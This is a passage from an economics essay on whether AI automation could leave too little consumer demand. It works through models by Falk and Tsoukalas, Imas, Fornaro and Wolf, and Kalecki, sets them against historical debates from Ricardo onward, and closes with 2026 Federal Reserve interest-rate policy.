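The biggest weakness is how the basic model treats the money that firms stop paying to workers. At 70% automation in the main example, firms save $70 in wages per 100 tasks. They pay $21 of it to AI suppliers, spend $24.50 on integration, and lose the remaining $24.50 through lower sales. The $45.50 they spend becomes income for the suppliers' staff and shareholders, consultants, electricians, and perhaps a power company, but in the model none of it comes back to the sector as spending. If these people spent half of it there, as the workers did, they would replace $22.75 of the $24.50 in lost sales. The true offset could be smaller, because some of that income might go to displaced workers in new jobs, whose earnings the model already counts, but it would still be far from zero.

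Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who spend part of their profits in the sector. In the seven-firm case, if owners spend half, the automation rate drops from 65% to 61%. With very many firms, the rate hardly changes, because each firm receives almost none of the extra spending that its own profits fund. In a version with no integration costs, owners' spending eliminates the externality if they spend at least ℓ/s of their profits in the sector, which is half in this example. When ℓ is larger than s, owners would have to spend more than they earn, so their spending cannot solve the problem in the cases where automation does the most harm.

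These results count spending by the owners of the firms that automate, but not by AI suppliers and other recipients of the saved wages. Even if displaced workers find no new income, total sales do not fall if everyone who receives the saved wages spends the same fraction of them in the sector as the workers did. As in the previous section's models, the externality arises only if money moves to people who spend less of it or spend it on something else. A model of one sector cannot settle whether owners and investors would spend the money differently from workers, because that depends on the whole economy.

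The size of the sector also matters. For a single industry, λ = 0.5 is far too high, because no industry's workers spend half their income on what they make. If they spent 2% of it there, the best joint rate in the many-firm example would be 68.6%, almost the same as the 70% that firms choose. A car industry, or even a car monopoly, would therefore have little reason to limit automation. Most of the lost spending would have gone to landlords, supermarkets and other industries. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude from this kind of spillover that their single sector understates the problem, but this is only partly right, because the money saved on wages also becomes spending in other industries.

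Each firm in the model makes a fixed amount, and the price falls until customers buy all of it. Firms therefore receive less money for the same quantity of goods, while people who lost their wages buy fewer of them and other customers buy more. Because there are no unsold goods or idle machines, the model does not show a demand slump or a fall in output. In the terms used earlier, it is closest to the claim that many people cannot buy although the economy still sells what it makes.

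In an extension of their model, Falk and Tsoukalas let an AI system produce more per task than a person, so output can grow. Each firm then automates even more, hoping to take customers from its rivals. Because all the firms do this, none gains market share, and their rate of automation moves further from the best joint rate. But goods also become cheaper. Falk and Tsoukalas note that their measure of welfare leaves out this benefit because it adds up money incomes, and they do not claim that better AI makes people worse off overall.

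Lower wages would give firms less reason to replace workers, but could still leave workers poorer overall. Suppose the wage in the many-firm example fell from $1 to 50 cents. Firms would automate only 20% of their tasks instead of 70%, but workers' total income would fall from $51 to $43 per 100 tasks.

The incentive to automate is the part of the argument that holds up best. One firm's decision has a large effect on its own costs and a tiny effect on national demand, so it would be strange for a manager to hold back for the sake of demand. Fornaro and Wolf's paradox of productivity rests on the same incentive, in a whole economy where owners do spend and invest. But the slump they describe can leave owners' income unchanged, which casts doubt on the claim that owners must lose too.

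The writer John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, accepts the mechanism but finds the proposed tax "kind of milquetoast". He sees the model as a restatement of Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which rivalry forces firms to damage the system they depend on. He adds the economist James Crotty's argument that firms may invest in a technology they think is overhyped because they fear a competitor will invest first. This is a good description of how an arms race might feel from inside a company, and it applies even if managers don't know what AI will save them. Ganz concludes that society should coordinate investment instead of leaving it to firms. The model gives little support for going that far, since in it a tax at the right rate is enough. To make a better case for coordination, one would have to show that governments cannot set such a tax, or that competition does other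 damage that the tax would not prevent.

There is also no direct evidence yet that the trap exists. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall while firms lay off many workers, starting with customer support, software services and banks' back offices. They concede that displacement has so far been too small for such a test. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because when every firm in a competitive industry cuts its costs, prices usually drop too, and profits can fall back without any customer having lost a job.

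### Would a slump speed up automation?

The process can feed itself, as it does in Citrini's scenario, only if falling sales make firms automate more. Falk and Tsoukalas's model has no such link. It covers a single period, and the general level of demand doesn't affect how much a firm automates. For the same reason, a basic income doesn't affect automation in the model. A recession would make firms poorer but wouldn't change how much they save by automating each task.

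In practice a recession could well make it easier for firms to automate. Reorganizing an office disrupts less business when there are few orders, and a manager who has already laid people off can decide not to hire them back. *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* gives some indirect support for this. It uses quarterly data from 1976 to 2013 to sort American occupations into two groups by how their employment moves over the business cycle. The groups roughly match routine jobs, which consist largely of set procedures, and non-routine jobs. Around 1990 the cyclical pattern of employment changed in both groups. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after the next three recessions, when output picked up but hiring lagged.

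That is what we would expect if firms used recessions to cut routine jobs permanently. But the data only track jobs, so moving a call center abroad would look much the same as automating it. Recessions may also just bring forward job losses by a few years, which would deepen a downturn without increasing total automation.

A slump also weakens some of the reasons to automate. Firms that expect poor sales have less reason to invest, and downward pressure on wages reduces the savings from replacing workers. In the many-firm example, if a recession made integration 20% cheaper, firms would automate 87.5% of their tasks instead of 70%. A 14% fall in wages would bring that share back to 70%.

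## Who else could buy: owners, investors and machines

The wages that firms save by automating can go to owners, suppliers, lenders or the tax office, and any of them can spend the money. In principle, an economy could lose most of its wage earners as customers and still sell everything it made. The buyers would be owners who consumed more, firms that bought machines and buildings, the state, or foreigners. Economists were already arguing about this two centuries ago.

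### The dispute of the 1820s

Jean-Baptiste Say defended his law in a letter to the English economist Thomas Malthus, republished by FEE (2018), a free-market foundation. He argued that people sell what they produce for money and use it to buy other things, so in effect they exchange products for products. Say concluded that "if certain goods remain unsold, it is because other goods are not produced". On this view, if shoemakers cannot sell their shoes, it is because farmers and tailors have not made enough to offer in exchange.

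Malthus thought that too much saving could stop this from working. He considered some saving necessary for growth, but warned that saving "pushed to excess, would destroy the motive to production", in a passage reproduced by the research organization Equitable Growth. If everybody were content with the plainest food, clothes and houses, nobody would have a reason to make better ones. In *Principles of Political Economy*, he devoted a section to "unproductive consumers", people such as landlords and servants who buy goods without making any for sale, and argued that they support the value of output.

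*Nuevos principios de economía política (textos seleccionados)*, a Spanish selection from an 1819 book by the Swiss economist Sismondi, treats the balance between consumption and production as the fundamental question of political economy. In *Functional socialism*, the British socialist Hobson quotes a passage in which Sismondi blames the unjust distribution of what machines produce, not the machines themselves.

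David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the time, agreed with Say that people always want more. But he came to think that machines could hurt workers badly, and added a chapter on this to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The chapter describes a capitalist who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay wages. Each year the workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, which covers their wages and a £2,000 profit. One year, half of them build a machine instead, so they produce only £7,500 worth of necessities. The owner takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. From then on, the machine and the remaining workers need to produce only enough to cover that profit and those wages.

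| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Output of necessities | £15,000 | £7,500 |

Output halves and the owner is no poorer, so the owner has no reason to avoid the machine.

This reasoning appalled the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch. He told Ricardo, in a letter printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8* (2005), that if it was sound, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book". McCulloch argued that firms install a machine only if it makes goods cheaper, and that cheaper goods leave customers with more money for other things. Ricardo replied with the example of a clothmaker who produces 10,000 yards at £2 a yard and pays out 9,000 of them in wages. With a machine, the clothmaker produces only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500 of them. Even if the price drops to £1.50,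 profit rises from £2,000 to £2,250, although much less cloth is made.

McCulloch objected that cloth would become more expensive if so much less of it came to market. Ricardo conceded that the price might rise for a while. But a higher price for cloth wouldn't restore the weavers' wages, so Ricardo had the stronger argument on the main point.

McCulloch had also accused Ricardo of adopting Malthus's position. In June 1821 Ricardo answered that the two doctrines were opposites. Malthus feared that machines would produce more than people wanted to consume, whereas Ricardo feared that they would reduce output, so that "the demand will be diminished, by the want of means of purchasing". In a second letter that month, Ricardo considered machines that could do all human work: "Nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist".

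In Ricardo's example, output therefore falls without a slump in demand. No machines stand idle, and the economy produces less because it has used its workers to build a machine that adds little. Ricardo expected the loss to be temporary, since cheaper goods would let owners save and invest more, and he thought everyone would gain if the machine raised output enough. AI that greatly increased what an economy could make would not fit the example, but the letter's last case, in which only owners can buy, would still apply.

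### How much owners would have to spend

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out a formula that puts a number on the problem. Leave out the state and foreign trade for a moment. Income equals spending, so

wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment.

If workers spend everything they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel out. Profits then equal what owners consume plus what firms invest. With the other buyers included, the identity becomes

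profits after tax = owners' consumption + investment + government deficit + net exports − workers' saving.

The deficit adds to profits because the state pays more into the private economy than it takes out. Workers' saving reduces profits because firms do not get the saved wages back through sales.

An identity does not show what causes what. In *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, Kalecki (1968) argues that spending determines profits. Owners can choose how much to invest and consume in the coming year, but they "cannot decide how much they shall sell and profit". Most of a year's investment follows from firms' earlier decisions, and owners' consumption responds to profits with a delay.

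Suppose that workers spend all their wages, that owners spend $40 on consumption and investment together, and that there is no state or foreign trade. Profits are then $40. If the labor share is 60%, this $40 is two-fifths of output, so output is $100. Automation then cuts the labor share to 5%:

| | Before automation | Owners still spend $40 | Owners spend $95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 5% | 5% |
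| Profits | $40 | $40 | $95 |
| Wages | $60 | $2 | $5 |
| Output | $100 | $42 | $100 |

If owners' spending stays at $40, profits stay at $40 too, and output falls to about $42, because profits are 95% of output. The slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model follows the same arithmetic. To keep output at $100, owners must raise their spending to $95. If AI also doubles what the economy can make, owners must spend $190 for all of it to be sold. With the old labor share, $80 would have been enough, because workers would have bought the other $120.

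The state can do some of the buying. If it borrows $20 and gives the money to workers, who spend it, profits in the middle column rise to $60 and output to about $63. The owners earn $60, spend $40 and lend the state the other $20. Kalecki argued in 1943 that business leaders might oppose such spending even though it raises their profits. Exports can raise profits in a single country in a similar way, but not in every country at once, because one country's trade surplus is another's deficit.

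### What the replies to Citrini prove

Several replies to Citrini's essay in February 2026 relied on the point that income always goes to someone. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, the economist Tyler Cowen answers the title's question with a flat no. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) He expects fast progress to give people extraordinary new things to buy. He argues that once prices have adjusted, producing more creates the income to buy more, and "the new output has to go somewhere". He also asks where the AI companies' revenue would come from if nobody could afford anything.

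In Citrini's example, a typical firm pays for AI with money it used to spend on payroll. The AI supplier can therefore earn more for a while before anyone buys an extra product, but the firm can't keep paying its bills without customers.

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), the economist Albrecht rejects "Ghost GDP", arguing that every dollar of output is someone's income. Owners consume part of their income and save the rest, and their savings finance investment. Albrecht also calls the scenario contradictory because it needs consumer spending to collapse while spending on data centers booms. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith complains that Citrini uses no explicit model, so readers cannot tell why the economy crashes. Smith can think of two vaguely plausible ways an AI boom could end in a crash, but he thinks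 neither is very likely.

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) took a similar position in a note for institutional clients. It argues that if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must be rising too. A lasting contraction would require wages to fall while investment, transfers and foreign demand all failed to make up for it.

These writers are right about the identity, and it rules out part of Citrini's story, because GDP cannot grow while every kind of spending falls. But the identity means only that somebody buys whatever the economy produces, and the economy can still produce less than it could. In the table above, income equals spending at outputs of both $42 and $100, and the identity also held in every year of the Great Depression.

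Albrecht's statement that savings finance investment has the same limitation. Suppose the labor share is 5%, output is still $100, and owners earn $95 but want to spend only $40. Firms cannot sell the other $55 of goods. If firms then cut production, owners' income falls until it matches what they spend. Saving then equals investment, but only because the economy has become poor enough. To get from the identity to Say's law, one has to explain why owners or firms would spend the extra $55 instead.

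Albrecht lists Imas among the economists who used standard tools and concluded that the scenario doesn't hold. This is only partly right, because Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy but also found conditions under which it would, and called them "not too crazy (at least on their own)".

### Could investment fill the gap?

Imas's basic model leaves out investment, so the collapse in that model doesn't answer Albrecht. An extension adds investment. Before AI arrives, output is $100, firms invest $15 of it, and their capital is worth $300. With the same MPCs as in the basic example, households spend $62 out of their income, and the remaining $23 of output is baseline consumption.

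When the labor share falls to 5%, the average MPC drops from 0.62 to 0.235. At an output of $100, households would now consume only $23 + $23.50 = $46.50. Firms would have to invest the remaining $53.50, more than half of everything the economy makes. If they keep investing 15% of output instead, output drops to

23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37.

Even if they doubled the investment rate to 30%, output would be just under $50.

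The required investment is also hard to sustain. If $15 a year just replaces worn-out capital, then investing $53.50 adds $38.50 to a stock of $300, an increase of nearly 13% in one year. Firms would need sales to grow about that fast to keep the new machines in use. Baseline consumption would become a smaller part of the growing economy, so the share of output that firms had to invest would rise further.

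In February 2026 Citadel Securities put actual AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP. That is far below the increase needed in Imas's example, which is more than 38% of GDP. It is much closer to the amount needed to offset the small shift in Fornaro and Wolf's model, where a fall of three percentage points in the labor share means that owners and firms have to spend an extra 3% of GDP to keep output where it was. AI investment at its present level could fill two-thirds of that gap if all of it were additional spending on domestic goods. Some of it surely is not, because many of the chips come from abroad and some companies have cut other projects to pay for AI.

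An investment boom could therefore offset a moderate loss of wages for some years. Whether it could permanently replace most consumer spending depends on what the new machines would be used for.

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, argued around 1900 that production need not be for consumers at all. He started from Karl Marx's tables of reproduction, which divide an economy into industries that make machines and materials and industries that make consumer goods, and show how fast each must grow for all their output to be sold. Tugan-Baranovsky concluded that total demand could grow even while consumption fell, as long as the industries expanded in the right proportions. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes at length a passage in which Tugan-Baranovsky imagines that machines have replaced every worker but one, who keeps "the entire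 colossus of machines" running. The machines make more machines and some goods for the owners. If the owners prefer to consume less, the economy can use coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, until the mines are empty.

Arithmetically, the owners of an automated economy could buy all its output while consuming little of it. If their machines are worth $500 and produce $100 of output a year, they could consume $5 and use the other $95 to build machines. After $25 worth of old machines have worn out, the stock is worth $570 and produces $114 a year. If the owners still consume only $5, they build $109 worth of machines, and again nothing remains unsold.

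In *The Accumulation of Capital*, the Marxist revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg thought that this kind of reasoning proved nothing about real economies, because accumulation can continue indefinitely in a table. She called production independent of consumption a "mirage". Tugan-Baranovsky had pointed out that industries making machines were growing faster than those making consumer goods. Luxemburg accepted this but saw it as a normal result of rising productivity, which added more stages to the production of consumer goods. She quoted the socialist Karl Kautsky's explanation that hundreds of firms now contributed to a single shirt by producing cotton, rails and steam engines.

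The Soviet leader Nikolai Bukharin made the same point about the machines. A bigger machine industry supplies more looms, the looms make more linen, and somebody has to buy it. If coal and iron served only to make coal and iron, he wrote, the last worker might as well do nothing all day.

This is a good argument that such an economy would be pointless, but it doesn't show that goods would go unsold. A sale requires a buyer with money and a motive, and the motive could be wealth, power or fear of a rival. The greater weakness is that most of the market would vanish if owners changed their minds. If the owners in the example decided that $570 worth of machines was enough, they would replace only the $28.50 worth that wore out each year, and total spending would drop from $114 to $33.50.

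Two recent works suggest why owners might not stop investing. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands. As long as machines need people, each additional machine earns less than the last, and investors eventually run out of good projects. Robots that need no people would stay useful as they multiplied, so owners could keep investing at a decent return, and their share of income would approach 100%.

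The economist Ricardo Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, adds a motive. Owners in this model value wealth for its own sake, as they do in Fornaro and Wolf's, and the richer they are, the lower the return they accept. In the long run, the return they require is

ρ / (1 + θW),

where ρ is their impatience, W is their wealth and θ is the strength of their desire for wealth. If ρ is 6% and θW is 1, they require 3%. If their wealth triples, they require only 1.5%. AI also stops the return on capital from falling for a while, because each new unit of AI capital supplies its own labor. The economy can therefore settle at either a small capital stock with little AI or a much larger one with a lower interest rate.

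Rational investors who start from the small capital stock never build up to the large one. Getting there takes a period of excessive optimism, in which high share prices encourage firms to build. Investors gradually learn that the extra return they expected does not exist. If firms have built enough by then, the large capital stock sustains itself even after share prices fall. Otherwise, the economy returns to the small one. Workers earn more with the large capital stock because they have more ordinary equipment to work with, although their share of income is smaller.

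Caballero's model shows how an AI bubble could leave something useful behind. It is less reassuring about demand, because it assumes that the economy always sells what it can produce and that people consume whatever isn't invested. Owners consume less during the boom to pay for the investment. Once the capital stock stops growing, firms invest only to replace what wears out, so workers and owners have to consume the rest. In this model, investment postpones the question of who consumes the output, perhaps for decades, but doesn't settle it.

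### Machines as customers, and owners who have enough

AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, are another possible group of buyers in Citrini's scenario. They book travel, compare insurance policies and pay one another in digital currency. Albrecht argues that this is massive new economic activity in an economy that is supposed to be stagnating.

Much of that activity would add nothing to final demand. Suppose an insurer's agent pays another agent $10 for weather data and uses it to write a policy that a household buys for $100. GDP counts only the $100, because the price of the policy already covers the data. If the data passes through five more agents, there are more payments, but the household still spends $100. An agent that books a holiday is spending its user's income. Agents can raise demand by finding things their users want to buy, or by giving firms a reason to build more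 data centers. They would become customers in their own right only if they could own money. They would then be a new kind of owner, and total sales would depend on how much of their income they spent.

That leaves the human owners, and the argument that they would spend is old. Ricardo quotes Adam Smith's remark that "the narrow capacity of the human stomach" limits the desire for food, while the desire for fine buildings, clothes and furniture seems to have no limit. Imas's island has only fish and coconuts, the kind of goods Smith thought people could have enough of. Citadel Securities gives a more recent example, John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that rising productivity would cut the working week to 15 hours by the early twenty-first century. Productivity did rise, but people mostly used it to consume more.

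This is good evidence that a whole population's wants keep growing over a century, but weaker evidence about how quickly a small group of rich people can increase their spending. On Imas's island, the owners would have to eat 50 times as much as they want. The increases are smaller in the example based on Kalecki's identity, where owners have to spend about 2.4 times as much as before to maintain output, and nearly five times as much if potential output doubles. Neither increase is absurd, since average living standards have risen by that much over a few generations, but AI might require owners to increase their spending that much within a decade.

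Some spending by rich people doesn't add to demand for new output, either. Trammell imagines quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Buying a beach creates no output and employs almost nobody. The money passes to the seller, who may or may not spend it.

Ricardo saw that what owners buy also matters. A landlord who spends £10,000 on servants employs many more people than one who spends it on carriages and furniture. In the example with a 5% labor share, suppose $20 of the $100 of output is personal services, such as live music or care, and all of that money goes to the people who provide them. The other $80 of output pays $4 in wages, so workers earn and spend $24 in total, and owners need to spend $76 instead of $95. If rich people want to deal with human beings, the labor share will not fall as low as 5%.

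Albrecht gives a more general reason why people would still have work. Suppose AI is 100 times better than a person at coding and ten times better at care. Using it for an hour's worth of care means giving up ten hours' worth of coding, while a person gives up only one, so it makes sense to leave the care to people. This principle, called comparative advantage, implies that people would have something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on. If an AI system costs $20 an hour and does ten hours' worth of care in that hour, a person offering the same care can't charge more than $2 an hour. Citadel Securities expects rapid automation to push up the price of computing power, which would raise the maximum a person could charge.

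### The opposite danger: too little saving

The collapse Imas describes happens because owners save too much, whereas in "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas summarizes, automation reduces output because people save too little.

People in this model work when they are young and live on their savings when they are old. Some write code, which firms combine with machines to make mass-produced goods. The rest provide personal services that only people can perform. Young people's savings pay for the economy's machines.

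Technology improves when code lasts longer. At first this causes a boom, because a programmer's work is worth more if firms can use it for years. But as old code accumulates, firms need less new code. Programmers move into personal services and push wages down there as well. Young people who earn less also save less, which leaves less money to invest in machines. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages end up 25% lower, and the stock of machines shrinks by 65%.

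Everything the economy makes is still sold. Output falls because there are fewer machines, not because demand slumps. This result depends heavily on the saving rate, which is low in that simulation. When Benzell and colleagues raise it far enough, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

The two models make opposite assumptions about who receives the income from capital. In "Robots Are Us" it goes to retired people who use up their savings, while in Imas's model it goes to rich people who already have most of what they want. Since the rich own most of the shares and tend to save more than others, too much saving seems more likely than too little if automation moves income to them. Taxing owners and giving the money to people who spend it at once would raise output on Imas's island, where machines stand idle, but in an economy already short of machines it could leave even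 less money to build them.

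## Whether falling prices and lower interest rates would restore demand

If owners and firms spend too little to buy everything an automated economy can make, firms with unsold goods might still close the gap by cutting prices, and the central bank might do so by cutting interest rates. Tyler Cowen, who sees no demand problem in a world of very capable AI, expects both kinds of cut to work.

### Cheaper goods

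Lower prices help anyone who still has an income. If all prices fall by 30%, a nurse whose pay stays the same can buy 43% more. But firms receive less for each item they sell. The economy as a whole is richer if prices fall because machines have made production cheaper, but if they fall only because firms can't find buyers, customers gain only what sellers lose.

In the 1940s the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou described a benefit of falling prices that sellers' losses do not cancel. Banknotes keep their face value when prices fall, so people who hold them become richer and can spend more. In principle, prices could keep falling until people felt rich enough to buy everything the economy makes. In his Marginal Revolution post, Cowen counts on this "Pigou effect" being significant. He also considers the objection that people who expect prices to fall further will hold on to their money,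 and replies that the new products will be too attractive to put off, especially as people expect to have plenty of everything later.

The Pigou effect is probably weak, because most money is also somebody's debt. When prices fall, a bank deposit buys more, but the bank's borrowers must repay dollars that are worth more. Kalecki made this objection in a 1944 reply to Pigou. Falling prices make the private sector as a whole richer only through its cash and other claims on the state. Suppose people hold $8 in cash for every $100 of yearly output, close to the American ratio. If prices fall by 30%, the cash buys $3.43 more at the old prices. If people spend 5 cents a year out of each extra dollar of wealth, consumption rises by 17 cents, or less than 0.2% of output. Government bonds are worth far more in total than cash, but rich households, banks and foreigners hold many of them, and taxpayers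 owe the money.

Someone with no wage and no savings gains nothing either way.

### Debts that stay the same

Falling prices can also reduce spending. The American economist Irving Fisher explained how in 1933, in a theory he called debt deflation. Debts are fixed in dollars, so when prices and incomes fall, borrowers have to sell more goods or work more hours to repay them.

A hypothetical couple earns $6,000 a month after tax and owes $300,000 on a 30-year mortgage at 6%, with payments of about $1,800 a month. One of them loses a job to automation, which halves their income, and all prices fall by 30%.

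| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Mortgage payment | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Left for everything else | $4,200 | $1,200 |
| What that buys, at the old prices | $4,200 | $1,714 |

Without a mortgage, the couple's new income would buy 71% as much as the old one. With the mortgage, they can buy only 41% as much of everything else. Prices would have to fall by 71% for them to buy as much of everything else as they used to. If their house was worth $400,000, it now sells for $280,000, less than they owe.

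If the couple keep paying, the lender gains, because the monthly $1,800 now buys what $2,571 used to. Savers with no debts also gain, as do people who keep both their jobs and their pay. Firms that borrowed to expand lose, and these could include firms in the AI industry. By late 2025 the largest cloud companies had issued more than $100 billion of highly rated bonds to pay for AI infrastructure, according to *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, by the New York Fed economist Lenzu (2026).

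The lender gains what the couple lose, $771 a month at the old prices, but the two may spend different shares of it. If the couple would have spent 90% of that money and the lender's shareholders spend 20%, consumption falls by $540 a month. If the couple stop paying, the lender loses money too and may lend less to others. Fisher's worst case is a spiral in which borrowers sell what they own to pay off debts, which pushes prices down further and makes the remaining debts harder to repay. Something like this happened in the United States between 1929 and 1933, when banks failed as prices fell.

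Falling prices are dangerous only when incomes fall too, as they would for people who lost their jobs to automation. If AI cuts the price of legal advice but people's dollar incomes hold up, their mortgages are no harder to pay.

### How a central bank closes the gap

A central bank sets the interest rate on very short-term loans, and other rates tend to follow. When it cuts the rate, borrowing becomes worthwhile for more building projects, and households buy more houses and cars. Share prices usually rise, so shareholders feel richer and spend more.

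In the earlier example, the natural rate was 0%, and each percentage point cut from the real interest rate added $2.50 of spending to an economy that could produce $100. Suppose automation now reduces spending by $3 at every interest rate. The natural rate then falls to −1.2%. If inflation is 2%, the central bank can still bring the real rate down to −1.2% by setting an ordinary interest rate of 0.8%, because borrowers repay in dollars that have lost value.

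If prices are falling by 1% a year, however, even an interest rate of zero is a real rate of 1%. Spending is then only $94.50, before any multiplier. Falling prices therefore make it harder for lower interest rates to restore demand.

At the zero lower bound, a central bank can still buy long-term bonds or promise to keep rates low for years, but the effects are less certain. Cowen doubts that an economy with advanced AI would get stuck there, because that would take "a pretty miserable environment for investment and also consumption". His argument is convincing while firms are racing to build data centers, but less so for the years after they have built them.

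### A boom that starts with inflation

Fornaro and Wolf also simulate the rise in the capital share from 40% to 43% with a central bank that adjusts the interest rate to keep everyone employed, instead of holding it fixed. Automation arrives gradually, with half of the remaining change happening each year. Output ends up 10% higher instead of 7% lower.

Investment drives this boom at first, because firms need more machines to use the new technology. Consumption drops, and workers' consumption drops most, because their share of income falls before the economy has grown much. In the long run, workers receive 57% of an output of $110, or $62.70, compared with $60 before.

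The surprise is that prices rise at first, although productivity is rising too. When machines take over tasks, firms need fewer people at the going wage. They will employ everyone only if real wages fall. Dollar wages are sticky in the model, so real wages have to fall through higher prices. At full employment, the relationship is

price level = (dollar wage × number of workers) / (labor share × output).

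If workers' total real pay, the bottom of the fraction, shrinks while dollar wages stay the same, prices rise. In the first year, the labor share falls from 60% to 58.5%. With Fornaro and Wolf's parameters, output rises by only about 0.35%, because firms have not had time to build machines. Workers' real pay drops from $60 to about $58.70, and prices rise by 2.2%. As firms add machines, output grows faster than the labor share shrinks, and inflation falls slightly below the central bank's target. Over the whole change, output has to rise by at least 5.3% to make up for the lower labor share.

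A central bank that refused to accept the inflation would have to raise interest rates, which would put people out of work. With the same parameters, employment would fall by about 4% in the first year. The problem is worst with what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which replace workers without making production much cheaper.

This result depends on automation reducing the demand for labor. If AI also created enough new tasks for people, real wages would not have to fall and prices would not have to rise.

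### When the natural rate falls

The investment boom raises the natural rate for a while. Once firms have the machines they want, the natural rate falls below where it started, because more of the economy's income now goes to owners, who save much of it. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the rate falls from 5.5% to about 4.7% in the long run.

That is still far above zero, but it is the return on machines and buildings, and a central bank controls something closer to the return on safe bonds. In another version of the model, bonds pay five percentage points less. The natural rate for bonds then starts at 0.5% and ends at about −0.35%, while the central bank cannot push the real rate below zero. The equations give these long-run results:

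| | Before automation | Rate kept at 0.5% | Rate stuck at 0% | Rate free to fall to −0.35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $93 | $102 | $110 |
| Workers' income | $60 | $53 | $58 | $63 |
| Owners' income | $40 | $40 | $44 | $47 |

When interest rates are stuck at zero, the economy loses most of the gain from automation, and workers end up poorer than before. Part of the loss is permanent, because firms that expect weak sales build fewer machines, which reduces how much the economy can produce.

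A third of a percentage point is unlikely to matter this much in a real economy, so the amounts are not a forecast. But if spending responds less to interest rates than it does in the model, a central bank would need a bigger cut to offset the same loss of demand. The result also depends on how far rates can fall. Fornaro and Wolf start the interest rate half a point above its lower bound, which they treat as a limit on the real rate. With steady inflation of 2%, the real rate could go as low as −2%, which would be more than enough to offset the loss of demand in this example.

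### What central bankers expect from AI

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in 2026, has been the best-known optimist about AI and inflation. In a November 2025 article that Lenzu quotes, Warsh predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". If so, the Fed could keep interest rates lower without prices rising sharply.

Lenzu thinks this is much less certain in the short run. AI lowers inflation only if it raises productivity more than it raises the cost of inputs such as chips, electricity and specialist staff. Firms that adopt AI must first clean up their data, train people and redesign their work, so productivity can fall before it rises. Meanwhile, the expectation of gains alone increases spending. In the third quarter of 2025, investment by five of the largest technology companies was more than 65% higher than a year earlier, compared with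 9% for the rest of the S&P 500.

Lenzu, like Fornaro and Wolf, sees a risk of inflation early on, but for different reasons. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, prices rise because workers' real pay has to fall. In Lenzu's argument, the risk comes mainly from spending that runs ahead of production and from firms that struggle with a new technology.

Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, takes a similar view to Lenzu's. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change ... Monetary Policy Today?*, cites a staff estimate of only a 25% probability that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. Data centers and rising share prices were already adding to demand. Musalem would therefore fight inflation first and cut rates later if the productivity gains arrive. This order seems safer, since a central bank can reverse an interest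 rate decision more easily than it can regain the public's trust after a long inflation.

Several officials also think AI has raised the natural rate. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, the Fed governor Barr (2026) argues that firms will want to borrow more to invest and that households expecting higher wages will save less. He has modestly raised his own long-run estimate and does not expect the AI boom to justify lower rates. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) reports that the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, had made a related point earlier that month, and that this put both officials at odds with the Trump administration.

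The argument about lost wages implies a lower natural rate instead. Another Fed governor, Cook (2026), said in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* that the natural rate might be higher now than before the pandemic, but could fall if well-off people came to receive a larger share of income. Musalem mentions the same possibility. Lenzu adds that people who fear for their jobs may save more, and calls the overall effect ambiguous. Fornaro and Wolf's simulation suggests that investment could push the rate up now and weak consumption could pull it down later.

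The link with wages has some historical support. "The R*–Labor Share Nexus" (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the US labor share and natural rate have both fallen significantly over the past 25 years. But its model traces both declines to common causes, so the pattern is weak evidence that a lower labor share reduces the natural rate. Dario Perkins, a TS Lombard economist quoted in a Reuters column, nevertheless thinks investors who expect permanently higher bond yields are probably wrong unless the wage share recovers.

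### Where US interest rates stand

For now, the Fed is trying to restrain spending. On 28 October 2026 it voted 10 to 2 to keep its main interest rate at 3.75–4%, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). The two dissenters wanted an increase, and the Fed had already raised the rate in September for the first time in three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026). After inflation picked up again in October, many of Fed chairman Warsh's colleagues signalled support for further increases, possibly in December. Many of them blame data centers for part of the inflation, but Warsh did not mention inflation in his speech on AI on 16 November, as Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) reports.

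Productivity is growing strongly, inflation is high and real wages are falling slightly, which is roughly what Fornaro and Wolf predict for the early years of automation. But tariffs and an oil shock have also raised prices, and unemployment is only 4%, so the match may well be a coincidence.

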